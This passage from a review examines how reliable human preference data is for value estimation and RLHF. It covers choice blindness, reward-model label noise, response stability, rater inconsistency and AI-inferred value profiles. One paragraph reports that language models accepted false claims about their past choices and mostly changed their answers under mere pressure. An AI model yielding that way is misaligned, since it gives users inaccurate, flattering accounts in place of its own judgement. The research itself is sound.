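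Participants caught 44 percent of the reversals of principles and 50 percent of the reversals of issues, counting those they reported only in the interview afterwards. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations, and by their unanimous judgement 53 percent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Many of the opinions in the missed reversals were more than mild, since these reversals averaged 4.4 points on the scale.

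### Wu's experiment with AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the same method to the comparisons that RLHF depends on. Fifty people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers and picked the better one. For ten of the pairs, a page then showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected.

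Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went undetected. Thirty-nine people missed all four of theirs, and the other 11 made all the detections. Wu gives a range of 86 to 94 percent for the non-detection rate, but this range is too narrow because it treats the 200 trials as independent, even though each person contributed four and the detections were concentrated in a few people.

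Wu then sorted the justifications by which of the two answers they described.

| What the participant wrote about | Number of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swapped answer | 42 (21%) | Praise for "a clear list of steps" that only the swapped answer contained |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus's plans that only the chosen answer contained |
| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |
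| The swap itself | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star, and the participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Such cases are the clearest examples of choice blindness, but they make up only about a fifth of the swaps. In 111 undetected cases, the justification matched one of the two answers, and 62 percent of these justifications matched the answer the person had really chosen. Wu interprets these matches as signs of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that many participants already knew why they had chosen their answer and typed the reason without rereading the page, so they missed the swap but their reasons could have been genuine. The shares are less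 certain than the overall detection rate because language models did the initial sorting, though Wu says it was then checked by hand.

Wu also tested whether language models would make more reliable judges. Wu asked 15 models, all from 2024 or 2025, to choose an answer and explain why, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost never accepted this, but they could still see their earlier explanations. When Wu first asked only for a choice, without an explanation, the share of false claims that one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, although six models still detected nearly all the false claims. Pressure was more effective than misinformation, with the median model changing its choice 91 percent of the time when Wu described that choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider.

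### Wrong labels in a reward model

Wu's other experiment measured how wrong choices in the training data affect a reward model. The data were 160,800 pairs of AI answers, each labeled with the answer an annotator preferred. Wu reversed a random share of these labels and trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data. The strength of the reward signal is the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, measured on pairs it has not seen.

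In a model with 86 million parameters, the gap halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong; in one with 2 billion, it halved at about 33 percent. Developers usually check accuracy instead, which is how often the model scores the preferred answer higher. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of the labels reversed, and by 2.5 points with 20 percent.

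A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 90 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the gap between their scores is $\ln(90/10) \approx 2.2$. If a sixth of the labels are reversed at random, the share favouring A becomes

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.9+\tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.1\approx 0.77$$

and the gap shrinks to $\ln(0.77/0.23)\approx 1.2$. It has almost halved, but A still scores higher, so the accuracy check notices nothing.

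A smaller gap is harmful only if it changes which answers win. To test this, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests, used the reward models to pick the best, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The picks got worse as the share of reversed labels rose. With half the labels reversed, they were no better than random, which is unsurprising because labels reversed at random half the time contain no information. More worryingly, reversing the 30 percent of labels where the two answers scored most alike nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the widest gaps left it largely intact.

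The 91 percent non-detection rate in Wu's experiment with people doesn't measure how many labels are wrong in practice, because Wu changed what participants saw after they had chosen, whereas an ordinary annotation platform records the choice they made. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when coin tosses would give 50 percent, which suggests that many of the pairs were close calls. But two people can disagree even if each would always give the same answer. To measure how often people change their own answers, researchers would have to ask them the same question again without swapping anything.

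### Failing to notice and failing to object

Several features of Wu's experiment made swaps easy to miss. The texts were unfamiliar, nothing important depended on the choice, and the justification page did not show the two answers side by side. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who never objected still described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice swaps they do not report. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a screen, asked which was more beautiful, and swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the manipulation and asked which pictures had been swapped, participants identified 84 percent of the swaps, with few false alarms.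 Of the swaps they had not reported at the time, they identified 83 percent.

Ten people had not reported the swaps during the experiment. Nine of them said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the displayed picture anyway. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, were wider after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not they reported the swap.

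This is strong evidence that people often notice swaps of colour photographs without saying so. Grassi and colleagues call it "conclusive evidence", but when they repeated the experiment with black-and-white faces and 23 people, participants later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had not reported. They may have missed the others, or noticed them and then forgotten, since people are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces. Wider pupils don't show that people noticed a swap, because mental effort can also widen pupils. The original card trick may also have been better than a computer screen at persuading people that they had misremembered.

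A participant who notices that her choice was swapped but plays along knows what she chose, so her behaviour isn't evidence that people lack insight into themselves. It's still a problem for an analyst, who gets a plausible reason for a choice the participant knows she didn't make. But she could correct the record if someone made it easy for her to object.

### Importance and commitment

Besides the moral survey, three studies of political opinions tested the expectation that people notice more swaps on questions they care about. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers about campaign issues before the 2010 Swedish election. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted that study for Argentina's 2015 presidential election and ran it mostly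 online. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, used a tablet that moved people's marks to the other side of the scale.

| Study | People with altered answers | Alterations detected | Effect of a stronger answer | Effect of self-rated conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral survey | 160 | 44% of principles, 50% of issues | More detection | None found for strength of moral opinions in general |
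| Swedish election | 113 | 22% | Distance moved made no difference | None found for political engagement or certainty |
| Argentine election, online | 2,472 | 45% | More detection | None found for certainty about one's vote |
| Swedish issues on a tablet | 118 | 58% | More detection | Unclear for importance and confidence on each issue |

The best predictor of whether people notice an altered answer is how strongly they agreed or disagreed with the statement. In the Argentine study, people detected about 25 percent of alterations to weak answers, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for the strongest ones. Each political side was better at detecting altered answers on an issue central to it, which was the distribution of wealth for government supporters and corruption for opposition supporters.

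This may be partly because strong answers had further to move. The Argentine software put altered marks just past the middle, so an answer of 95 out of 100 moved 55 points, to 40, while an answer of 55 moved only 15. In the tablet study, Strandberg and colleagues tried to separate the effect of distance from that of opinion strength. If only distance mattered, moving a mark further past the midpoint should help people notice the change about as much as starting further from it. It seemed to help less, which suggests that the strength of the opinion matters too. Even so, participants in the moral survey missed 31 percent of reversals when their original answer was at the end of the scale.

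People's descriptions of their own commitment are less useful. People who considered themselves politically engaged or morally firm were generally no better at catching alterations. The tablet study asked about each issue separately, and its estimates suggested that people detected more alterations on issues they rated as more important or were more confident about, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

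Studies also conflict on whether personal relevance helps people notice swaps. Grassi and colleagues cite one study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85 percent of swaps, and another in which people caught almost all changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no such effect, and in McLaughlin and Somerville's *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (2013), 100 people making investment and pension choices caught at most 37 percent of swaps. Firm opinions on familiar matters are probably harder to swap unnoticed, but an analyst can't reliably identify such opinions by asking people how committed they are.

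### Haidt's account of moral reasoning, and replies to it

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, in which people usually feel almost at once that something is morally right or wrong, then look for arguments to support that judgement. For example, a woman might feel alarmed when she hears that the government wants to read private e-mail, then talk about civil liberties when someone asks her why. Haidt allowed that reasoning sometimes changes a judgement, especially when the arguments come from other people, but he thought this happens much less often than people suppose.

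The moral survey supports Haidt in one respect, since people readily found arguments for positions they had not taken. But Hall and colleagues argue that if gut feelings had produced the original answers, the reversed answers should have felt wrong. They conclude that deliberation and argument matter more in moral judgement than theories like Haidt's imply.

The Argentine data weaken this objection. Rieznik and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in two altered and two unaltered answers. Among 816 people who caught neither alteration, 60 percent were less confident in both altered answers than in the unaltered ones, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance. Among answers equally close to the middle of the scale, average confidence was 74 out of 100 for undetected alterations and 80 for unaltered answers. The altered answers may therefore have felt slightly wrong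 to people who didn't ask to change them.

Even if Haidt is right that the verdict comes before the reasons, the reasons may still be true. The woman may feel alarmed within a second because she has cared about privacy for years. In that case, her concern for privacy caused her verdict, although she put it into words only afterwards.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) offers another reply. It argues that sceptics who cite the stockings experiment confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that introspection is only supposed to reveal the process. On this view, a shopper could correctly report that she compared the stockings and judged one pair to be finer, without knowing that its position had influenced her. An analyst relying on her report would still not learn that position affected her choice.

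A stated reason can express a person's value even if it didn't cause her choice. A shopper who says she picked the softest of four identical pairs of stockings is mistaken, but she may well care about softness and pay extra for it elsewhere. A resident might give most of her points to an option because it is listed first, then write that the municipality should take the lead, and firmly hold that view. On Scheffler's account, whether she values something depends on whether she treats it as a reason when she deliberates, and one mistaken explanation is weak evidence that she doesn't.

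This reply works better for identifying which values people hold than for ranking them. Some participants in the moral survey defended a position minutes after rejecting it. A person who cares about both privacy and safety could sincerely argue against surveillance and then for it, drawing on a different value each time. Her arguments would show that she holds both values but not which matters more to her, and an estimate of her values needs to include that ranking.

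### Motivations and choices in value estimates

The experiments cast more doubt on the override than on the other methods for the Dutch consultation, because the override treats a resident's silence about a value as evidence. In the stockings experiment, position influenced many participants' choices, but none of them mentioned it. Position isn't a value, and people may be more willing to mention cost or landscape, but it would be risky to assume that whatever they leave out didn't matter.

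These experiments don't mean that choices should take priority over stated reasons. Participants often accepted a reversed choice as their own, so a record that a person has reviewed and confirmed can still be wrong. In Wu's experiment, the justification was sometimes better evidence than the displayed answer. In 69 cases, it described the answer the participant had chosen while the page displayed the other one. When a resident's motivation conflicts with her points, she may have misread the scale or marked the wrong option, which is a further reason to ask her, as Liscio and colleagues propose.

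Agreement between residents' points and their motivations is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two are not independent evidence. Residents wrote their motivations after dividing their points, and in the swap experiments many people fitted their reasons to whatever choice they were shown. Organisers could get more independent evidence by asking residents what matters to them before showing them the options.

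Asking for reasons can change people's views. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that people who accepted an altered answer as their own still leaned towards it a week later. If an analyst shows a resident a wrong estimate of her values and asks her to explain it, she may come to agree with it.

A stated reason is more convincing if it also predicts a choice other than the one it was given to explain. Suppose a resident writes that she supported a scheme because neighbours would run it together. The organisers could offer residents two new schemes, one run by neighbours and a slightly cheaper one run by a company, and vary which one residents see first. If she and others who gave the same reason choose the neighbour-run scheme despite its higher price, regardless of the order, then cooperation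 probably matters to them, even if something else decided their first choice.

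## Repeated questions: how stable people's answers about values are

A single answer can't show whether a person has a settled view. The resident who votes yes on the solar subsidy might vote yes every time the town asked, or only four times out of five, or she might have no opinion and have simply ticked a box. To tell these cases apart, the town would have to ask again and measure response stability, which is how often a person gives the same answer to the same question.

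### Answers from people without a view

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side the next time, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing coins.

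People whose answers changed between interviews had probably not changed their minds. Answers from the first interview predicted those from the third as well as answers from the second did. If people's views had been drifting, the second interview's answers should have predicted better. The survey researcher Tom W. Smith (1981) adds in *Nonattitudes* that the overall split of opinion hardly moved, so thousands of changes of mind would have had to cancel out almost exactly.

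Converse proposed a "black and white" model in which some people hold a firm opinion and never change it, and everyone else answers at random. These random answers are called non-attitudes. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse supposed that a small third group had really changed their minds about those.

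If the model holds for a question on which 65 percent of people repeat their answer, the share $s$ with a firm opinion satisfies

$$s+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)=0.65$$

so $s$ is 30 percent. The other 70 percent are guessing, and half of them repeat themselves by luck. More than half of the people who give the same answer twice (35 out of 65) would then have no opinion at all.

Critics instead blamed vague questions, which can lead someone with a steady attitude to answer on one side one year and on the other the next. Converse partly answered them by showing that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave considerably more stable answers to the same questions. Bad wording therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may affect people more when they have thought little about the issue. Smith argues that both sides drew too sharp a distinction, since people range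 from having no idea what a question means to having weak or confused feelings about it.

Many people will admit to having no opinion if the form lets them. Smith reports that offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share of people who say they don't know by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 survey that asked people to place themselves between liberal and conservative, the share rose from 4.7 to 22.4 percent when the option was offered. A consultation that leaves the option out will count most of these people as having views.

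### Preferences built while answering

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) illustrates constructed preferences with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research on preferences best fits the third umpire's view.

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), in which 173 students saw pairs of imaginary bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning \$4 and a 1 percent chance of losing \$1. The long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning \$16 and a 67 percent chance of losing \$2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they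 named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

Of the 173 students, 127 (73 percent) asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions, but 83 percent of students never made the opposite reversal. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the ones they kept. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough downwards, while people choosing between bets have no such starting point. Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect but, according to Slovic, succeeded only in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

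Lichtenstein interviewed one student who had faced a similar pair of bets three times, with payoffs in points. Each time he chose the safe bet and priced it at 400 points, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, she explained how she could take points from him. She would sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and then buy the safe bet back for 401. He would end up with no bet and 149 fewer points. He laughed and saw the point, but he didn't think it would be right to price the long shot below 400, and he would still be happier playing the safe bet.

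Asking this student the same question again would not have exposed the problem, because his choices were perfectly stable and his prices always put the long shot first, even though the two methods gave different rankings. Researchers can repeat a question to check whether the answer is stable, but they have to ask it in a different way to find out whether the answer depends on how they ask.

### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

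Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how stable people's answers are when a moral choice is hard and the stakes are high, though hypothetical. Participants read about two invented patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 cases, including six that appeared in every session (twice per session in the second study). The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make repeated cases harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, so the results cover only the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers.

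A person's stability on a case is the share of times she gave her more common answer. In the second study, average stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 percent on the three uncontroversial cases and between 85.8 and 87.9 percent on the three controversial ones. In one controversial case, participants chose between an underweight patient who had waited five years and would gain ten years of life and an obese patient who had waited three years and would gain twenty. They split 53 to 47.

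Boerstler and colleagues say in summary that people changed their answers to controversial cases roughly 10 to 18 percent of the time across the two studies. The averages they list for the cases that really divided participants run from 10 to 14 percent. Stability on these cases varied widely from person to person, from 50 to 100 percent. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated case.

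The measure slightly overstates how consistent people are. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would score about 59 percent on average, because one side usually gets ahead by luck. But 86 percent is far above that, and the near-even split on the case above comes mostly from disagreement between people.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On that case, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Difficulty is a more likely explanation. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. People were less stable when the two patients' scores were close (the correlation between stability and the gap was 0.43). Some of this correlation is built in, because the weights came partly from the same answers, and someone who keeps switching between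 two patients will seem to value them about equally. But *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, also found more instability on scenarios that participants themselves considered difficult.

Easy cases reveal little about a person's values because nearly everyone answers them alike. Close cases show how she trades years of life against years of waiting, but her answers to them are the least reliable. She may also give different answers because she is indifferent between the patients. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who considers two patients equally deserving can pick either one without being inconsistent, although the choice still matters to the patients.

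An unstable answer can also change the estimate built on it. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session and used it to predict the participant's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs on average. Some disagreement is inevitable with so few answers per session. When the researchers replaced the participants with a fixed set of rules applied perfectly consistently, the models still agreed on only 88.6 percent of pairs. So perhaps 11 of the 20 points of disagreement come from having too few answers and the other 9 from people answering differently, though real people's rules may be harder to learn than the invented ones.

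Models of different people agreed on 73.4 percent of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person were fitted to one session each.

*Moral Change or Noise?* also reports that models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random variation would not increase with the time between sessions, so some of those participants were probably changing how they decided. Averaging all the answers of a participant who changed would mix their old view with their new one.

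### What asking three times repairs

Suppose a person gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time, about the average for the controversial kidney cases, and each answer is independent of the others. Two askings agree if both give the usual answer or both give the other one:

$$0.86^2+0.14^2\approx 0.76$$

If she answers three times and the researcher takes the majority, the result matches her usual answer with probability

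$$0.86^3+3\times 0.86^2\times 0.14\approx 0.95$$

Asking three times therefore cuts the error from 14 percent to about 5 percent. Comparing only two interviews can also make people's answers look less stable than they are. If 24 percent of answers change between the two, 86 percent of the answers in each interview were still people's usual ones.

The gain from taking the majority of three answers depends on everyone wavering a little. Suppose instead that 72 percent of people never change their answer and 28 percent toss a coin, as in Converse's model. Average stability is again 86 percent, but the majority is no better than a single answer, because the firm people were already right and the majority of three coin tosses is still a coin toss. The extra questions do help identify the coin-tossers, since three-quarters of them will contradict themselves at least once when asked three times.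 The kidney participants fell between these two cases.

Memory can also distort the calculation, because a person who recalls her first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, and her later answers then add little information. Repeating the question would not have corrected the researcher's mistake about the student with the two bets, because the form of the question caused the mistake and would have stayed the same each time.

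### Repeated judgements of AI answers

Wu's choice-blindness experiment did not show how often people change their minds about AI answers when their choices are not swapped. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of cases. This rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better.

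Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, so some of those counted as changing had only moved to a tie. Ten people are too few to estimate the rate reliably. Still, a quarter of the strong preferences had changed after three days, and RLHF usually collects each judgement only once.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI systems' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI system were. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9 percent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 35.7 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

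The PluriHarms figure overstates how much people waver. It covers only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that four of these differ in meaning. For instance, one request is about how a school records grades, and its partner is about what personal details the school keeps on pupils. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 100 of the 240 ratings counted as inconsistent come from people who scored the worse request clearly higher, as the researchers thought they should. Software that measures text similarity can't be relied on to detect such differences.

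The three pairs that do mean the same thing are better evidence. In these pairs, 16.7 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a rewording of it 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to wording. That is plausible for the reactor requests, because one version scored 15 points higher on average. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, large gaps were almost as common but the averages were within about a point of each other, which looks more like people wavering at random. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so the data can't separate the two causes for any one person.

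PRISM includes cases where a person scored the same reply more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 44 cases, a person's scores for the same reply from the same AI model differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Proposed treatment |
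|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret answers cautiously |
| Measurement artefact, such as confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
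| Genuine preference, here one not yet settled | 1 | An AI agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use it, and preserve disagreement between people |

The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57 percent labelled non-attitudes does not estimate how common non-attitudes are in general. The labels also depend on judgement. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they labelled every inconsistent rating of small talk a non-attitude. But a rater might have scored the greeting by comparing it with other replies she had just seen. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. Consistency checks also don't detect differences in how raters understand "helpful".

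### Removing inconsistent raters

Dropping people who answer inconsistently, on the grounds that their answers contain little information, can change the results, as it did in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of requests.

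They take this to mean that inconsistency makes judgements more lenient. Part of the link may come from the scale. Someone who gives nearly every request 95 or more will almost never produce a 15-point gap, so she will count as consistent even if she gives each request little thought. A lenient rater who uses the whole scale can produce such a gap far more easily.

Removing inconsistent raters also changes whose opinions count. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter would not obviously exclude any one group. But it would exclude more of the lenient raters, and probably some people who waver because they see two sides of a hard question. The researchers say it is still unknown whether an AI system trained on the remaining ratings would behave better. A more cautious policy would discount only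 the answers that fail a repeat test and keep the rater's other answers.

Some machine-learning researchers would argue that richer noise models can already handle all this without a taxonomy. Such a model can estimate how erratic each rater is and how confusing each item is, then weight the ratings accordingly. It can also treat someone who picks answer A 75 percent of the time as having a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that interpretation for many constructed preferences, but they object that a single scale of noise hides differences that call for different remedies. For example, an answer that depends on the wording, unlike a non-attitude, is still informative as long as the wording stays fixed. They add that the errors they found tend to go in one direction, which standard noise models handle badly.

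That last point is not decisive, because a flexible enough model could include a lean for each rater. The objection about wording is stronger. Suppose two people each pick A 75 percent of the time. One mildly prefers A and sometimes wavers. The other always picks A when the question mentions safety and B when it mentions freedom, and three-quarters of her questions happened to mention safety. A model fitted only to their choices will give them the same score, but the second person would always pick B on a questionnaire that mentioned freedom throughout. To tell them apart, researchers have to deliberately vary the wording and record which version each person saw.

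## Comparisons of AI-inferred values with people's own accounts

Repeating a question shows whether a person's answers are consistent, but not whether someone else has understood her values. Checking that requires an account of her values that does not come from the estimator. The Dutch energy study used outside evaluators. Most studies of AI estimates compare them with the person's own account, usually collected through a questionnaire developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

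### Schwartz's questionnaires

Schwartz treats values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. His original theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as stimulation and hedonism tend to go together and opposites such as stimulation and conformity conflict. A later version splits the ten into 19.

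In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who finds it important to care for nature, and rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). They never have to name their own values. Versions with 21 and 40 items cover the ten values, and a 57-item version has three items for each of the 19 values.

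Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each person's average rating across the whole questionnaire from her score for each value. If two people both average 4 on the tradition items, but the first averages 5 overall and the second averages 3, their adjusted tradition scores are −1 and +1. These scores show how much a value matters to a person relative to her other values, but not whether she cares strongly about any of them.

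The questionnaire relies on people describing themselves as they are, not as they would like to be. Their answers also depend on how items are worded. One respondent hesitated over an item about wanting a "secure and stable" country because she thought agreeing might make her sound like a Republican. The questionnaire also produces a single profile per person, which, as Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) point out in *Value Faces*, cannot show whether that person expresses different priorities with different people.

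### A month of chats with a bot

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a language model could fill in the questionnaire for people based only on casual conversation. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. Each person chatted with Day, a bot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to act like a good friend and did not mention values in the instructions. Participants sent an average of 159 messages over about 24 days, on subjects such as work, family, games and dinner. They also completed the 57-item questionnaire themselves. A language model then answered the same items on each person's behalf, using only the chats, and gave a reason for every answer.

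The model matched the person's own rating exactly 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. But two ratings picked at random would be within one point of each other 44 percent of the time, because 16 of the 36 possible pairs are that close.

Agreement varied widely from value to value. The last column below gives the quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

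| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 29% | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46% | 79% | 0.41 |
| Stimulation | 35% | 62% | 0.37 |
| Equality and justice | 27% | 57% | 0.35 |
| Self-direction of action | 43% | 73% | 0.32 |
| Protecting nature | 37% | 70% | 0.26 |
| Tradition | 19% | 54% | 0.15 |
| Power through wealth | 22% | 49% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 21% | 54% | 0.08 |
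| Face (public image) | 19% | 51% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction of thought | 38% | 75% | 0.01 |

Across all 19 values, the kappas average about 0.25. Self-direction of thought has the lowest, although the model's ratings were within a point of participants' own on three-quarters of its items. This can happen when the model and nearly all participants rate a value highly, because the model's ratings then match the group's without showing which members care more about the value. The low kappa is also partly due to the questionnaire. Participants' own answers to the three items were barely consistent with each other (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.18, where a figure near 1 means that the items measure the same thing), so even someone who knew the participants perfectly would have struggled to match their scores.

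Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the two sets of scores at the level of whole values. Part of this correlation may come from priorities that most people share. A model that ignored the chats and gave everyone the profile of a typical young adult would probably also produce some correlation, and comparing the two correlations would show how much the chats added.

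The model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition and power, a tendency that Yun and colleagues think it probably inherited from its training data. The conversations may have contributed, since people have little reason to bring up religious customs in casual conversation with a chatbot, and the model sometimes assumed that people didn't care about subjects they hadn't mentioned. One man rated the security of his country 5, but the model rated it 2 because he never seemed to think about the subject, when it had just not come up. In pilot tests of another system, Koo and colleagues found that the model also gave low ratings to values people had not discussed, unless they let it answer "no data".

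Other mistakes came from reading too much into what people did say. The model inferred that one participant cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, but he rated wealth 5. A woman had written that she lived as if "embarrassed to exist", so the model gave her the maximum score for avoiding public shame. She gave herself a 3, explaining that she didn't much care what others thought of her.

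### Choosing between two charts

Participants then saw two unlabelled charts, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one based on the model's, and picked the one that better represented their values. Fifteen of the 20 chose their own chart and five chose the model's.

The 75 to 25 split could also arise if half of the participants could tell which chart fitted them and the other half guessed, so it doesn't show that the AI knew a quarter of them better than they knew themselves. Some of the five who chose the AI's chart did have good reasons, though. One realised that she had misread several items. Another, a Korean woman, thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of the scale, and said she would answer more decisively, as the AI had, if she took the questionnaire again. Participants may also have favoured the chart based on their own answers because they remembered giving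 those answers.

In a separate blind test, participants rated how much an AI's answers to five questions, on subjects such as wealth and love, sounded like them. On the six-point scale, answers based on their chats averaged between 4.8 and 5.0, depending on the type of question. Answers based on their questionnaire scores averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, and answers based on random values averaged between 3.4 and 3.7. Some participants gave the random answers middling scores because they were pleasant and vague enough to suit anyone. The ratings also reflected tone as well as content, so an answer could score well by copying how someone writes.

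### Why being convinced is weak evidence

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. The question was about AI in general, so participants could agree without thinking their own profile was accurate. Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived alignment from actual alignment and present their results as evidence of perceived alignment.

The model's explanations could also persuade people when the explanations were wrong. The man who had rated national security 5 read the model's reason for estimating 2 and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Because he agreed after reading the model's argument, his agreement is not independent evidence for the estimate. People in the choice-blindness experiments likewise defended answers they had never given.

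Some changes of mind were probably corrections. One participant saw from the model's reasoning that he had misunderstood the questions. Another had rated her concern for nature at 5 but thought the model's rating of 2 was fair, because she cared about nature but did little for it. She had separated what she values from how she acts, which the questionnaire had not prompted her to do. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a person has learned something about herself or given in to a fluent argument. Researchers could estimate how often people give in by showing some participants a stranger's profile, supported by equally fluent reasons, and counting how many accept it.

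### Different values with different people

A month with Day shows a person in only one relationship, and people may show other sides of themselves elsewhere. One of Yun and colleagues' participants compared herself to the moon, of which we see only one side. Koo and colleagues studied this using 79 chat logs uploaded by 18 people, each log from a conversation with one person or group. A language model rated how strongly the participant expressed each of the ten values in each conversation, and the software combined the ratings into one profile per relationship.

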